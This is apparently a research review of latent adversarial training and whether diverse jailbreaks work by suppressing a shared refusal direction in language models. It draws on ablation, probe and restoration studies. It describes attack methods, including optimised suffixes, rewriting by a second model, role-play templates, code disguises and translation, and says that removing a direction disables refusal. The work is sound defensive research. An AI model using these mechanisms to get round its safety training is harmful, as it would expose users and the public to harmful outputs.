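# Whether jailbreaks converging on a shared internal direction makes latent adversarial training durable

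## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a way of making a neural network harder to attack. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make the network fail, then trains it to behave correctly on them. LAT instead searches for failures by changing the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer, and trains it to answer correctly despite the changes. Researchers apply LAT to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, mostly to make them keep refusing harmful requests.

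Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks that look nothing alike seem to work by suppressing the same internal signal. If they do, a model that has learned to refuse without that signal might resist jailbreaks nobody has invented yet. This is one argument for latent adversarial training.

### Refusal and jailbreaks

A language model first learns to predict text from a large amount of writing, and can then continue almost any request, including harmful ones. Developers then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that helps with most requests and declines some. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of data for teaching refusal. Demonstrations pair a harmful request with a refusal for the model to imitate. Preference comparisons pair a harmless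 answer with a harmful one and mark the harmless answer as better. The developer then trains the model to favour the preferred kind of answer, often by reinforcement learning. Nobody would use a model that refused everything, so developers also include ordinary requests with helpful answers, and they watch for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, interpret earlier work as showing that post-training mostly suppresses a model's unwanted abilities rather than removing them, so an attacker may be able to recover them. *Jailbroken* (2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt by submitting a modified version of it.

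In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) sort the modifications by what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can compute how a small change to the prompt would change the odds of a harmful answer. GCG, a widely used white-box attack, uses this information to search for a string to append to the request. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read the responses. Some write role-play scenarios by hand, and others have a second language model rewrite the request until one version succeeds.

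### A direction for refusal

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a list of (typically) some thousands of numbers, and every layer of the network reads that vector and adds something to it. Leaving out details such as normalisation, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe the step from layer *l* to the next in this way:

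$$\mathbf{x}^{(l+1)} = \mathbf{x}^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}$$

The attention term, Attn, brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP term comes from a small network that works on each token separately. Because the layers only add to the vector, it is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. The model's activations are the vectors it computes at each layer for each token.

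A vector with *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions in which the numbers can change together. The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode high-level concepts as such directions, so that how far an activation extends along a direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers have studied many concepts in this way, including truth, sentiment, humour and refusal, which is the one relevant to this report.

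The usual recipe for finding its direction needs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. The researcher runs the model on both, averages the activations within each set, and subtracts:

$$\mathbf{r}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(x)$$

Here **h**⁽ˡ⁾(*x*) is the activation at layer *l* for a token at the end of prompt *x*, after the model has processed the whole request but before it begins its answer. The difference in means is the refusal direction.

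Papers apply the recipe differently. Arditi and colleagues average over 128 prompts of each kind and repeat the subtraction for every layer and for each of the formatting tokens that follow the request. They then keep the vector that best turns refusal off when they remove it and on when they add it. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) sample 500 prompts of each kind, use only the last token, and compute a vector for each layer, which they call the refusal feature. In both versions, the harmful prompts are also the ones the model refuses, so the subtraction alone can't show whether the vector tracks the recognition of harm, the tendency to refuse, or some mixture.

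To find out whether the direction influences refusal, researchers intervene on it. The basic intervention is ablation, which removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction. With **r̂** for the direction scaled to length one:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and activations averaged (5, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference in means would be (4, 0), and ablating that direction would turn an activation of (4.6, 2.3) into (0, 2.3). Ablation overshoots here because the first number averages 1 on harmless prompts. Yu and colleagues account for this by setting the component along the direction to its average over harmless prompts instead of to zero.

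### Adversarial training on inputs and on activations

The mathematics of adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem, a game between an attacker and a trainer:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

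The loss *L* measures how far the output of a network with weights θ is from the correct answer *y*. The attacker picks a perturbation δ, a change to the input *x*, from a set *S* of allowed changes to make the loss as large as possible. For images, *S* might contain every change too slight for a person to notice. The trainer picks the weights that make this worst loss small on average.

The choice of *S* determines which attacks a solution protects against. Mądry and colleagues point out that a small worst-case loss over *S* guarantees that no attack in *S* can fool the network. This guarantee does not cover changes outside *S*, and inside *S* it is only as good as the trainer's search for the worst case, which is itself a hard optimisation problem.

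Text makes that search much harder. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted slightly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that GCG's settings are 500 steps with 512 queries to the model at each, so optimising one 20-token suffix takes 256,000 queries. Repeating such a search throughout training takes a lot of compute.

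Activations are continuous, so the attacker's half of the game becomes easy again. Split the network into a part *f* that turns the prompt into activations and a part *g* that turns those activations into an output. In the formulation of Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, only the place of the perturbation changes:

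$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The bound ε limits the size of the perturbation. An early essay, *Latent Adversarial Training*, described the same contest as one between an Agent, the model in training, and a Surgeon, its adversary. The adversary in the version above is untargeted, so it seeks any departure from the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted adversary, which pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer. Yu and colleagues skip the search and ablate the refusal direction as the perturbation, which takes less computation.

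In latent adversarial training, the disturbances to a model's activations stand in for whatever unknown prompts might do to the model. Casper and colleagues say that an attacker who can alter activations directly is not the threat they have in mind. The substitution is imperfect, because the adversary can produce some activations that no real prompt would cause. Casper and colleagues count this looseness as an advantage, because a trainer can provoke a failure by altering activations without finding the prompt that leads to it.

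### What "durable" means

The standard measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils under attack, as classified by a judge. The judge is usually another language model and can be wrong in either direction. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that in some of their own tests, most of the successes counted by the automatic judge may have been failures. A low rate also means little without the rate of over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

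The rate depends just as much on the attacker. In a static evaluation, the researcher tests the defence with attacks chosen before it existed, typically published jailbreak prompts that worked on an earlier model. A defence can block all of these and still miss close variants. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and optimises against it. Nasr and colleagues add that running a generic attack program such as GCG on the defended model is not adaptive, because nobody has adjusted the program to the defence. They also assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, as is normal in computer security, but grant that some protection does depend on how much computation an attack needs. Good cryptography is secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, which is not true of a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

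A defence is durable if it keeps most of its robustness when adaptive attackers have time and a large budget. For example, two models might both let through 2% of harmful requests on a fixed benchmark, but after a month of determined attack, one lets through 8% and the other 90%. Only the first is durable, even though both had the same benchmark score.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) use "durable" differently in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, where it describes a safeguard that is hard to remove by modifying the model's weights. That property matters for models that anyone can download and retrain, and *TamperBench* (2026) tests for it separately as tamper resistance. A model whose weights stay on a company's own servers is durable in the sense that matters for jailbreaks if it withstands years of hostile prompting, even if an hour of retraining would remove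 its refusals.

Qi and colleagues draw a comparison with safes that also applies here. One rating, TL-15, certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim of durability for a language model likewise needs to specify the attacker's skill, access and time.

### The inference and its gap

The argument from a shared direction to a durable defence has three premises.

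1. Jailbreaks succeed by suppressing one shared representation, the refusal direction. This is the convergence claim.
2. Training the model to refuse while the trainer ablates that representation closes this route.
3. Attackers have no other route that they can afford.

If all three premises hold, the trained model is durable. Yu and colleagues explicitly use the convergence claim to justify the training method. They argue that attacks share a mechanism and ablation imitates it, so trainers should apply ablation during training. Coalson and Hong likewise describe refusal in current models as having a single point of failure. Researchers tend to leave the premise about other routes unstated, and it does not follow from the other two.

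An invented example shows why. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal measure *a* is above 1. Harmful requests score 3, and every known jailbreak lowers the score to 0, so the convergence claim is exactly true. The trainers ablate *a* and train until the model refuses whenever either *a* or a new measure *b* is above 1. The old jailbreaks still lower *a*, but they no longer work because *b* stays at 3. Then an attacker finds a prompt that lowers both measures after a weekend of computing. Premises 1 and 2 are true here, but premise 3 is false.

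The convergence claim describes attacks on models that had not yet had latent adversarial training. Attackers had no reason to look for a harder method while an easy one worked, so their convergence is little evidence of how many other methods exist. The refusal direction is also specific to one set of weights. Training changes the weights, and the new model's refusals must still depend on something inside it, which may be just as easy to suppress once an attacker looks for it. In terms of the min-max formula, a trainer who uses only ablation reduces the set of perturbations to one, and any resulting guarantee covers only that perturbation.

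Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a related objection about behaviour in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*. They argue that ablating one direction tends to produce plain compliance, whereas real jailbreaks also elicit harmful material as role-play, hypothetical scenarios, code or text in other languages. A model trained to refuse when that direction is ablated may not be prepared for these other forms.

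Casper and colleagues, however, expect activations to be a better place than prompts to look for unknown failures, because a network's inner layers represent a vast range of inputs in a more compressed and abstract form. Prompts with nothing in common as text may produce similar activations a few layers in. If every disguised harmful request had to pass through one narrow region of activation space, defending that region would be enough. But whether every such request must do so depends on how models work, and the claim could be false even if every jailbreak so far had passed through that region.

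Each premise needs different evidence. The convergence claim requires that different kinds of jailbreaks push the model away from refusal along the same direction, which researchers can check by measuring activations. Showing that this push makes the jailbreaks work requires an intervention, such as restoring the suppressed component during a jailbreak and checking whether refusal returns. To test whether training stops attacks from working this way, researchers can train the model while ablating the direction, ablate it again afterward, and count refusals. Static evaluations also help here, because they show whether attacks that relied on the direction before training still succeed.

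The only way to test the premise that no practical attack remains is to have people or programs try to break the finished defence. Deployed systems add evidence from attackers whom researchers did not select. Image classifiers provide a precedent, since researchers have been attacking and defending them for much longer. One practical attack that works refutes the premise, while a run of failed attacks supports it only to the extent that the attackers were capable and tried hard.

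## Do different jailbreaks move activations the same way?

The convergence claim began when Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes, such as those GCG searches for, suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes this as the same effect as ablation, achieved through the input instead of by editing activations. Later studies recorded activations under many other attacks, including role-play, rewriting and requests disguised as code, but such recordings can show only correlation, not cause.

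### The average shift

Yu and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They took 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, and attacked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with GCG and three other methods. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request, AutoDAN evolves a prompt with a genetic algorithm, and HumanJailbreaks is a set of templates that people wrote by hand. For each attack *A* they kept only the prompts that succeeded, and averaged the change in activations at each layer:

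$$\mathbf{r}_A^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[\mathbf{h}^{(l)}(A(x)) - \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(x)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the plain request and *A*(*x*) is its jailbreak version. They then compared this mean shift with the reversed refusal direction, which points from harmful prompts towards harmless ones. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

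For a baseline, Yu and colleagues pooled the harmful and harmless prompts, split them randomly into two groups, and used the difference between the groups' averages as a direction. They plotted the cosines for each layer and described them as "significantly higher than chance". This held for all four attacks in all three models, except in the earliest layers. When they reduced the activations to two dimensions, the jailbreak prompts were closer to the harmless prompts than the plain requests were, and even closer in the upper layers.

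In a space with so many dimensions, a cosine can be well above chance and still be small. The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions typically differs from zero by about 1/√*d*, which is about 0.016 for Llama-3-8B's 4,096-dimensional activations. A cosine of 0.1 would be six times that, yet only 1% of the shift's squared length would lie along the refusal direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so chance agreement is larger than this formula suggests. A baseline built from real activations is therefore the right choice, but beating it only rules out coincidence.

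A low cosine would not refute the convergence claim either. A jailbreak may change a prompt's length, topic, style and language at once, and the mean shift includes the effects of all these changes. The component along the refusal direction could be a small part of that shift and still be what stops the model from refusing.

The alignment might also come from how researchers choose the refusal direction. They choose it because it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, so plain harmful requests lie near one end of it. Almost any large change to such a request might move it back towards the middle, whether or not the model then complies. Comparing successful jailbreaks with failed ones would help test this, but Yu and colleagues averaged over successes only. Some of those averages may also include very few prompts. In the paper's main evaluation, AutoDAN succeeded against the undefended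 Llama-3-8B about 2% of the time, which would be eight prompts in 400.

Coalson and Hong measured the cosine between the refusal direction and the activations themselves, instead of the direction of the change. They averaged it over all layers, for plain harmful requests and for jailbreak versions. Their six attacks included the four above, plus PAP, which rephrases requests persuasively, and FlipAttack, which scrambles the word order. All six lowered the cosine substantially, by up to 83%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports a marked drop in this cosine on adversarial prompts. One weakness of the measure is that the cosine can fall if the component along the refusal direction stays the same while the rest of the activation grows.

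Coalson and Hong add that the attacks suppress the direction "in most cases", and this qualification matters more for durability than the 83% figure. Suppose plain requests have a refusal signal of 10, and an attacker has 100 successful jailbreaks. Ninety lower the signal to 1, while the other ten leave it at 10 and succeed in some other way. The average is 1.9, a drop of 81%, and the mean shift points away from refusal. A defence that blocked every jailbreak that lowers the signal would still miss the other ten, and attackers would soon use only those. Researchers have to examine attacks and prompts individually to find such exceptions.

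### Harm and refusal come apart

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared more attacks than either of these studies. They tested 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts on Qwen1.5-14B, MPT-7B and two sizes of Vicuna. For each jailbreak type that worked well on a model, they computed a "jailbreak vector", which is the average difference between activations with and without the jailbreak, at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer. Within each model, every pair of these vectors had a positive cosine similarity, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, although vectors from jailbreaks that ask for a Wikipedia article were a little less similar to the rest.

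Geometry alone could produce these numbers, so they are weaker evidence of a common mechanism than they look. All the vectors for one model start from the same point, the average activation of the plain requests. Suppose that point and the average activations of two jailbreak types are all equally far apart. They form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between the two jailbreak vectors is 60°, which has a cosine of 0.5. Two jailbreaks could therefore have a cosine of 0.5 with nothing in common except that both differ from a plain request. Ball and colleagues also ran a steering test, in which they subtract one jailbreak's vector while the model processes another. This test is better evidence of a shared component, but it is an intervention.

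They also tested whether jailbreaks weaken the model's representation of a request as harmful. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words and sentence structure, then took the difference in average activations between the two sets as a harmfulness vector. Because the paired questions are so similar, this vector is less likely to reflect differences in topic or phrasing than one computed from unrelated sets of prompts. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks had a much lower cosine similarity with the harmfulness vector at the end of the instruction. The drop was largest in Vicuna-13B and much smaller in MPT-7B.

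How far a jailbreak lowered the harmfulness cosine did not predict how often it succeeded. Two types tended to lower the cosine most, one that hides the request among unrelated tasks and one that hides it among requests for poems. The poem jailbreak succeeded on 33% of prompts in Vicuna-13B, while a role-play jailbreak called AIM succeeded on 97%. In Qwen1.5-14B, another role-play jailbreak lowered the cosine less than most and still succeeded 97% of the time. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering perceived harmfulness may not be the only way for a jailbreak to succeed. They suggest that a model may detect the harm but fail to refuse, or that its training to follow instructions may override refusal.

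*HARC* (2026) provides more direct evidence of this split, using separate directions for harm and for refusal. In the model studied there, the two are entangled at layer 12 but nearly at right angles by layer 27. At that later layer, successful jailbreaks show three patterns:

| Attack | Harm direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a role-play template | raised | lowered |
| PAIR, rewriting by a second model | lowered | raised |
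| CodeAttack, a request posed as a coding task | lowered | lowered |

Successful PAIR prompts do not suppress refusal here at all. This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that PAIR moves activations against the refusal direction, but the two studies probably use "refusal" for different vectors. Yu and colleagues' difference-in-means vector can mix recognition of harm with the tendency to refuse, so an attack that reduces only the harm part would still move activations against it. All jailbreaks could therefore suppress this mixed vector while working in different ways.

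When a trainer ablates the refusal direction on a plainly harmful request, the rest of the activation still reflects that request, and the model can learn to refuse based on the remaining evidence. A rewritten prompt may contain much less evidence of harm. For example, one PAIR prompt shown by Coalson and Hong replaces a question about smuggling with a request for a travel guide to a fictional island where people exchange "curious items". The harm signal on such a prompt may be low partly because the text contains little sign of harm, so ablating a direction during training may imitate this attack poorly.

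### Differences between layers and components

A single average over layers can also hide where attacks diverge. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models with up to 13 billion parameters. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones at each layer. When they applied the probes to successful jailbreaks, the probes classified most of them as harmless in roughly the first ten layers. In roughly the last ten, the classifications differed by attack. In Llama-2-7B, the probes classified two attacks that wrap the request in another task and one that sets it in a fictional scene as harmless throughout, but classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful by the final layers.

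The attacks look most alike in the early layers, where the probes are least reliable, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In Llama-2-7B, the probes reached about 99% accuracy on ordinary prompts only from around layer 10, and the attacks diverge in the layers where the probes work well.

He and colleagues also studied attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer. In Llama-2-7B, one head contributes most to refusing harmful requests and another contributes most to agreeing to harmless ones. The table gives both heads' activity during successful jailbreaks, scaled so that the refusal head's activity is 1 on plain harmful prompts and the agreement head's is 1 on harmless prompts.

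| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (fictional scene) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting inside another task) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon (code completion) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN (genetic algorithm) | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
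| PAIR (rewriting by a second model) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

He et al. conclude that every attack suppresses the refusal signal and strengthens the agreement signal, but their results do not fully support this. GCG and PAIR leave the refusal head at full strength and activate the agreement head, while GPTFuzz weakens the refusal head and barely affects the agreement head. The pattern also depends on the model. In Vicuna-7B, PAIR lowers the refusal head to 0.69, while ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon leave it at 1.00.

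The table shows that attacks with similar effects on the total refusal signal in the residual stream can produce those effects through different components. It does not show that GCG leaves the refusal direction as a whole unchanged, because a prompt could lower the total while one head stays active. In the same model, GCG also pushes a key MLP layer away from refusal.

Jailbreaks also differ in when they weaken the refusal signal. Some jailbroken answers begin with an apology and a refusal, then supply the harmful material. In an AutoDAN example, He et al. saw a strong refusal signal over the first few words of the answer that then faded. Yu et al. and Ball et al. took their main measurements at the end of the prompt, where such an attack would appear to have failed.

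*NeuroBreak* (2025) describes a similar division between attacks. An expert who used its visual analysis tool found that three attacks that put a template in front of the request shared one failure pathway, while TAP, which rewrites the request, followed a different and less conspicuous one. This is one person's reading of a few cases, but rewriting attacks also differ from the others in *HARC* and, for Llama-2-7B, in the refusal-head measurements, although GCG is grouped with PAIR there. Rewriting attacks are therefore a good place to look for any minority route that average shifts hide.

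### Shared representations in different models

Jailbreaks built for one model often work on another, which also suggests a common cause. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses per prompt from each model.

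The researchers compared the models' internal representations using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in one model, did the same in a second model, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. Because the prompts were harmless, the refusal mechanism should have little effect on this measure. They then checked how well a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other.

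Among the 380 ordered pairs of models, jailbreaks never transferred poorly between models with highly similar representations. They also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for good transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues also increased the similarity by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. In one case it rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more likely to work on the model it imitated, although the imitator had never seen that model's answers to harmful requests.

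Angell and colleagues infer that jailbreaks exploit the way models represent text in general, rather than quirks of one model's safety training. This supports part of the convergence idea by making a common weakness more plausible. But overlapping neighbourhoods describe the layout of a whole space, so they don't identify the weakness as a refusal direction. The finding could even count against latent adversarial training, because if the flaw lies in representations that a model needs for ordinary work, changing how the model refuses may leave the flaw in place. Angell and colleagues recommend safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers that check its answers.

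*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) provides closer evidence for a common refusal direction. It took the direction found in one model architecture, mapped it into the activation space of another and removed it there. In all six transfers, this raised attack success as much as removing the second model's own direction did. Removing a random direction mapped the same way did not have this effect.

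By contrast, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating the same training from scratch changes which prompts the model refuses. This is compatible with Angell and colleagues' result, because two models could depend on equivalent refusal directions while different wordings suppress the direction in each. Angell and colleagues measured whether stronger jailbreaks tend to transfer, and even a strong tendency allows many exceptions among individual prompts. Those exceptions are a problem for defenders, because a list of prompts that fail against one model is a poor guide to which will fail against another, even if both were trained the same way.

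### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

The strongest observational evidence against convergence comes from Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 attack methods, ran them on five models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and had an automatic judge mark each attempt as a success or a failure. They then trained probes to predict the outcome from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The simplest was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation *x*:

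$$\hat{y}(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\mathbf{w}^{\top}x + w_0)$$

The weights **w** define a direction, so a linear probe tests whether successful jailbreaks lie further along some direction than failed ones. The other probes were small neural networks, which can also detect patterns that no single direction captures.

When the training and test prompts came from the same attacks, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for two Llama models and a Mistral model, and at least 70% of the time for Gemma and Qwen. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would give 50%. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth, holding out each attack in turn. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and often worse than random guessing. Accuracy was consistently higher only for the Mistral model, which had not had explicit safety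 training. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of the prompt.

This finding and Yu and colleagues' could both be true, because the studies make different comparisons. Yu and colleagues compare successful jailbreaks with the plain requests behind them, while Kirch and colleagues compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones. Suppose every jailbreak, successful or not, lowers the refusal signal from 10 to about 2, and other factors then decide the outcome. The mean shifts of all attacks would line up with the reversed refusal direction, but a probe that read this direction could not tell successes from failures.

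One such factor is whether the model understands the request. Some of the 35 attacks disguise the text, for example by replacing letters with digits, and a model may fail to decode it. The judge counts an attempt as successful only if the answer fulfils the harmful request, so the failures include muddled answers as well as refusals. A probe that learned from nine attacks to recognise refusals could do worse than guessing on a tenth attack whose failures are mostly muddled answers.

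The probes may also be predicting success from the type of attack. Ball and colleagues found that activations cluster clearly by jailbreak type, so it is easy to identify the attack from them. Some attacks succeed much more often than others. Unless successes and failures are balanced within each attack, a probe can score well by identifying the attack and predicting its usual outcome, which doesn't work for attacks absent from the probe's training data. This would inflate the probes' scores on known attacks and make the drop on held-out attacks weaker evidence about jailbreak mechanisms.

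Small samples make the problem worse. The best attack on Llama-3.2-3B succeeded on only 14% of the study's 300 harmful requests, or about 42. Ten attacks could provide at most about 420 successes, or 840 examples after adding an equal number of failures. A linear probe has a weight for each of the 3,072 numbers in an activation. With more weights than examples, many probes fit the training data perfectly, and nothing in the training favours the one that uses the refusal direction. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features.

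The probe results still count against a stricter version of the convergence claim, that a jailbreak succeeds exactly when the refusal signal at the end of the prompt falls below some fixed level. If that were true, a probe reading that signal would work on every attack, including new ones. A direct test would fix the refusal direction in advance, choose one threshold using some attacks and apply it to the others, so that the probe could not rely on shortcuts.

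Existing results suggest that the threshold would work better within one attack than across different attacks. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) varied the persona given to Llama-2-13B under a single attack. A persona's average position along the refusal direction had a correlation of 0.96 with the attack's success rate. The p-value of 0.009 implies only about five personas, so the exact correlation means little, but in the smaller Llama-2-7B, ten paraphrases of each persona did fall close together along the direction. Ball and colleagues compared different attacks and found no clear relation between how much an attack reduced perceived harmfulness and how often it succeeded.

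## What happens when the direction is removed or restored

To test whether jailbreaks work because the refusal signal falls, researchers change the signal directly and observe how the model responds. The results bear on three claims: that removing the direction is enough to make a model stop refusing, that existing jailbreaks work by suppressing it, and that any jailbreak would have to suppress it. The third claim is the strongest, and a defence that protects only this direction depends on it.

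### Removing and adding the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran the original experiments on 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers ablated the refusal direction, refusals largely disappeared and the models gave answers that a separate classifier marked as unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

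Ablation does little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

Two later studies give figures for undefended models. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model fulfilled.

| Model | Tested by | Plain request | Direction ablated |
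|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Coalson and Hong | 1.0 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Coalson and Hong | 2.5 | 92.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Coalson and Hong | 2.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Coalson and Hong | 1.5 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yu and colleagues | 10.4 | 53.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Yu and colleagues | 41.1 | 85.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Yu and colleagues | 28.7 | 92.8 |

The two results for Llama-3-8B show how much the success rate depends on the method. Yu and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three automatic judges, while Coalson and Hong used one. To remove the signal, Yu and colleagues reset it to its average on harmless prompts, because zeroing it had seemed to degrade the model in early trials. They also warned that zeroing might not stop Llama-3-8B from refusing. Coalson and Hong zeroed it and got the higher success rate.

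Removing the direction does not always stop a model from refusing. Arditi and colleagues tested models with the direction removed on 159 harmful requests, both with and without their system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation). Llama-2-70B fulfilled 63% of the requests without its system prompt but only 4% with it, and Llama-2-7B fulfilled 80% without and 23% with. The system prompt made little difference in Qwen-7B (75% without, 79% with). Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that the wording alone does not explain the gap. Llama-2 therefore seems to have some way of refusing that still works without this direction.

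### The same direction in other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated a set of English prompts into 13 other languages. They computed the direction from the English prompts and removed it while models answered 572 harmful requests in each language. Compliance rose substantially in every language, which suggests that the direction doesn't merely track English phrases. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, bringing compliance close to 90% or higher in nearly all the languages.

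The exception was Yoruba, in which the models had learned little refusal. Removing the English direction raised Gemma-2-9B's compliance with harmful requests in Yoruba from 57% to 87%. Adding the direction lowered the model's compliance to 0% in most languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba.

Although the languages share a refusal direction, translating a request can still jailbreak the model. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the unmodified requests in English and 29.2% in Korean. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to a weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts in languages other than English. If they are right, some translated requests succeed because they raise the refusal signal only a little, which leaves little for an attacker to suppress.

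The reported numbers only partly support this explanation. On a measure of how cleanly the two groups of prompts separate, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Chinese and Thai. Yet it complied with only 3.5% of the German requests, compared with 11.9% of the Chinese ones. In Yoruba, its separation score was higher than in those three languages, at 0.32, but it complied with 83% of requests.

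### Restoring the direction during an attack

Ablation shows what happens to a model without the refusal signal, but not how a jailbreak works. For that, researchers run a successful jailbreak while putting the signal back. Yu and colleagues did this by setting the component along the direction to its average on plain harmful requests:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + \bar{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{harmful}}$$

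In the earlier two-number example, harmful requests averaged (5, 1) and the first number was the refusal signal. If a jailbreak moved the activation to (1.5, 3), restoration would change it to (5, 3), leaving alone the second number, which stands for everything else the jailbreak did. The experiment therefore tests whether the jailbreak still works when only its effect on this direction is undone.

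Yu and colleagues reran the successful jailbreaks from their activation measurements, which covered four attacks on three models, with the direction restored. Attack success fell sharply in every case, and they conclude that restoration "effectively disables all attacks". This is the broadest causal evidence that known jailbreaks depend on the direction. But they did not compare restoration with a random change of the same size, so some of the drop could come from disturbing the model in any way.

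In a narrower test, Coalson and Hong compared restoring the refusal direction with adding a random vector of the same size. They had given Gemma-2-9B extra refusal training, using examples in which a harmful opening is followed by a refusal, but FlipAttack still succeeded 82% of the time, as often as before the training. The attack reduced activation along the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction while the model wrote its answer cut attack success to 0%, while adding the random vector left it at 80%. This is strong evidence about one attack on one model, but Coalson and Hong chose the case to explain why the training had failed there, so it may not be typical.

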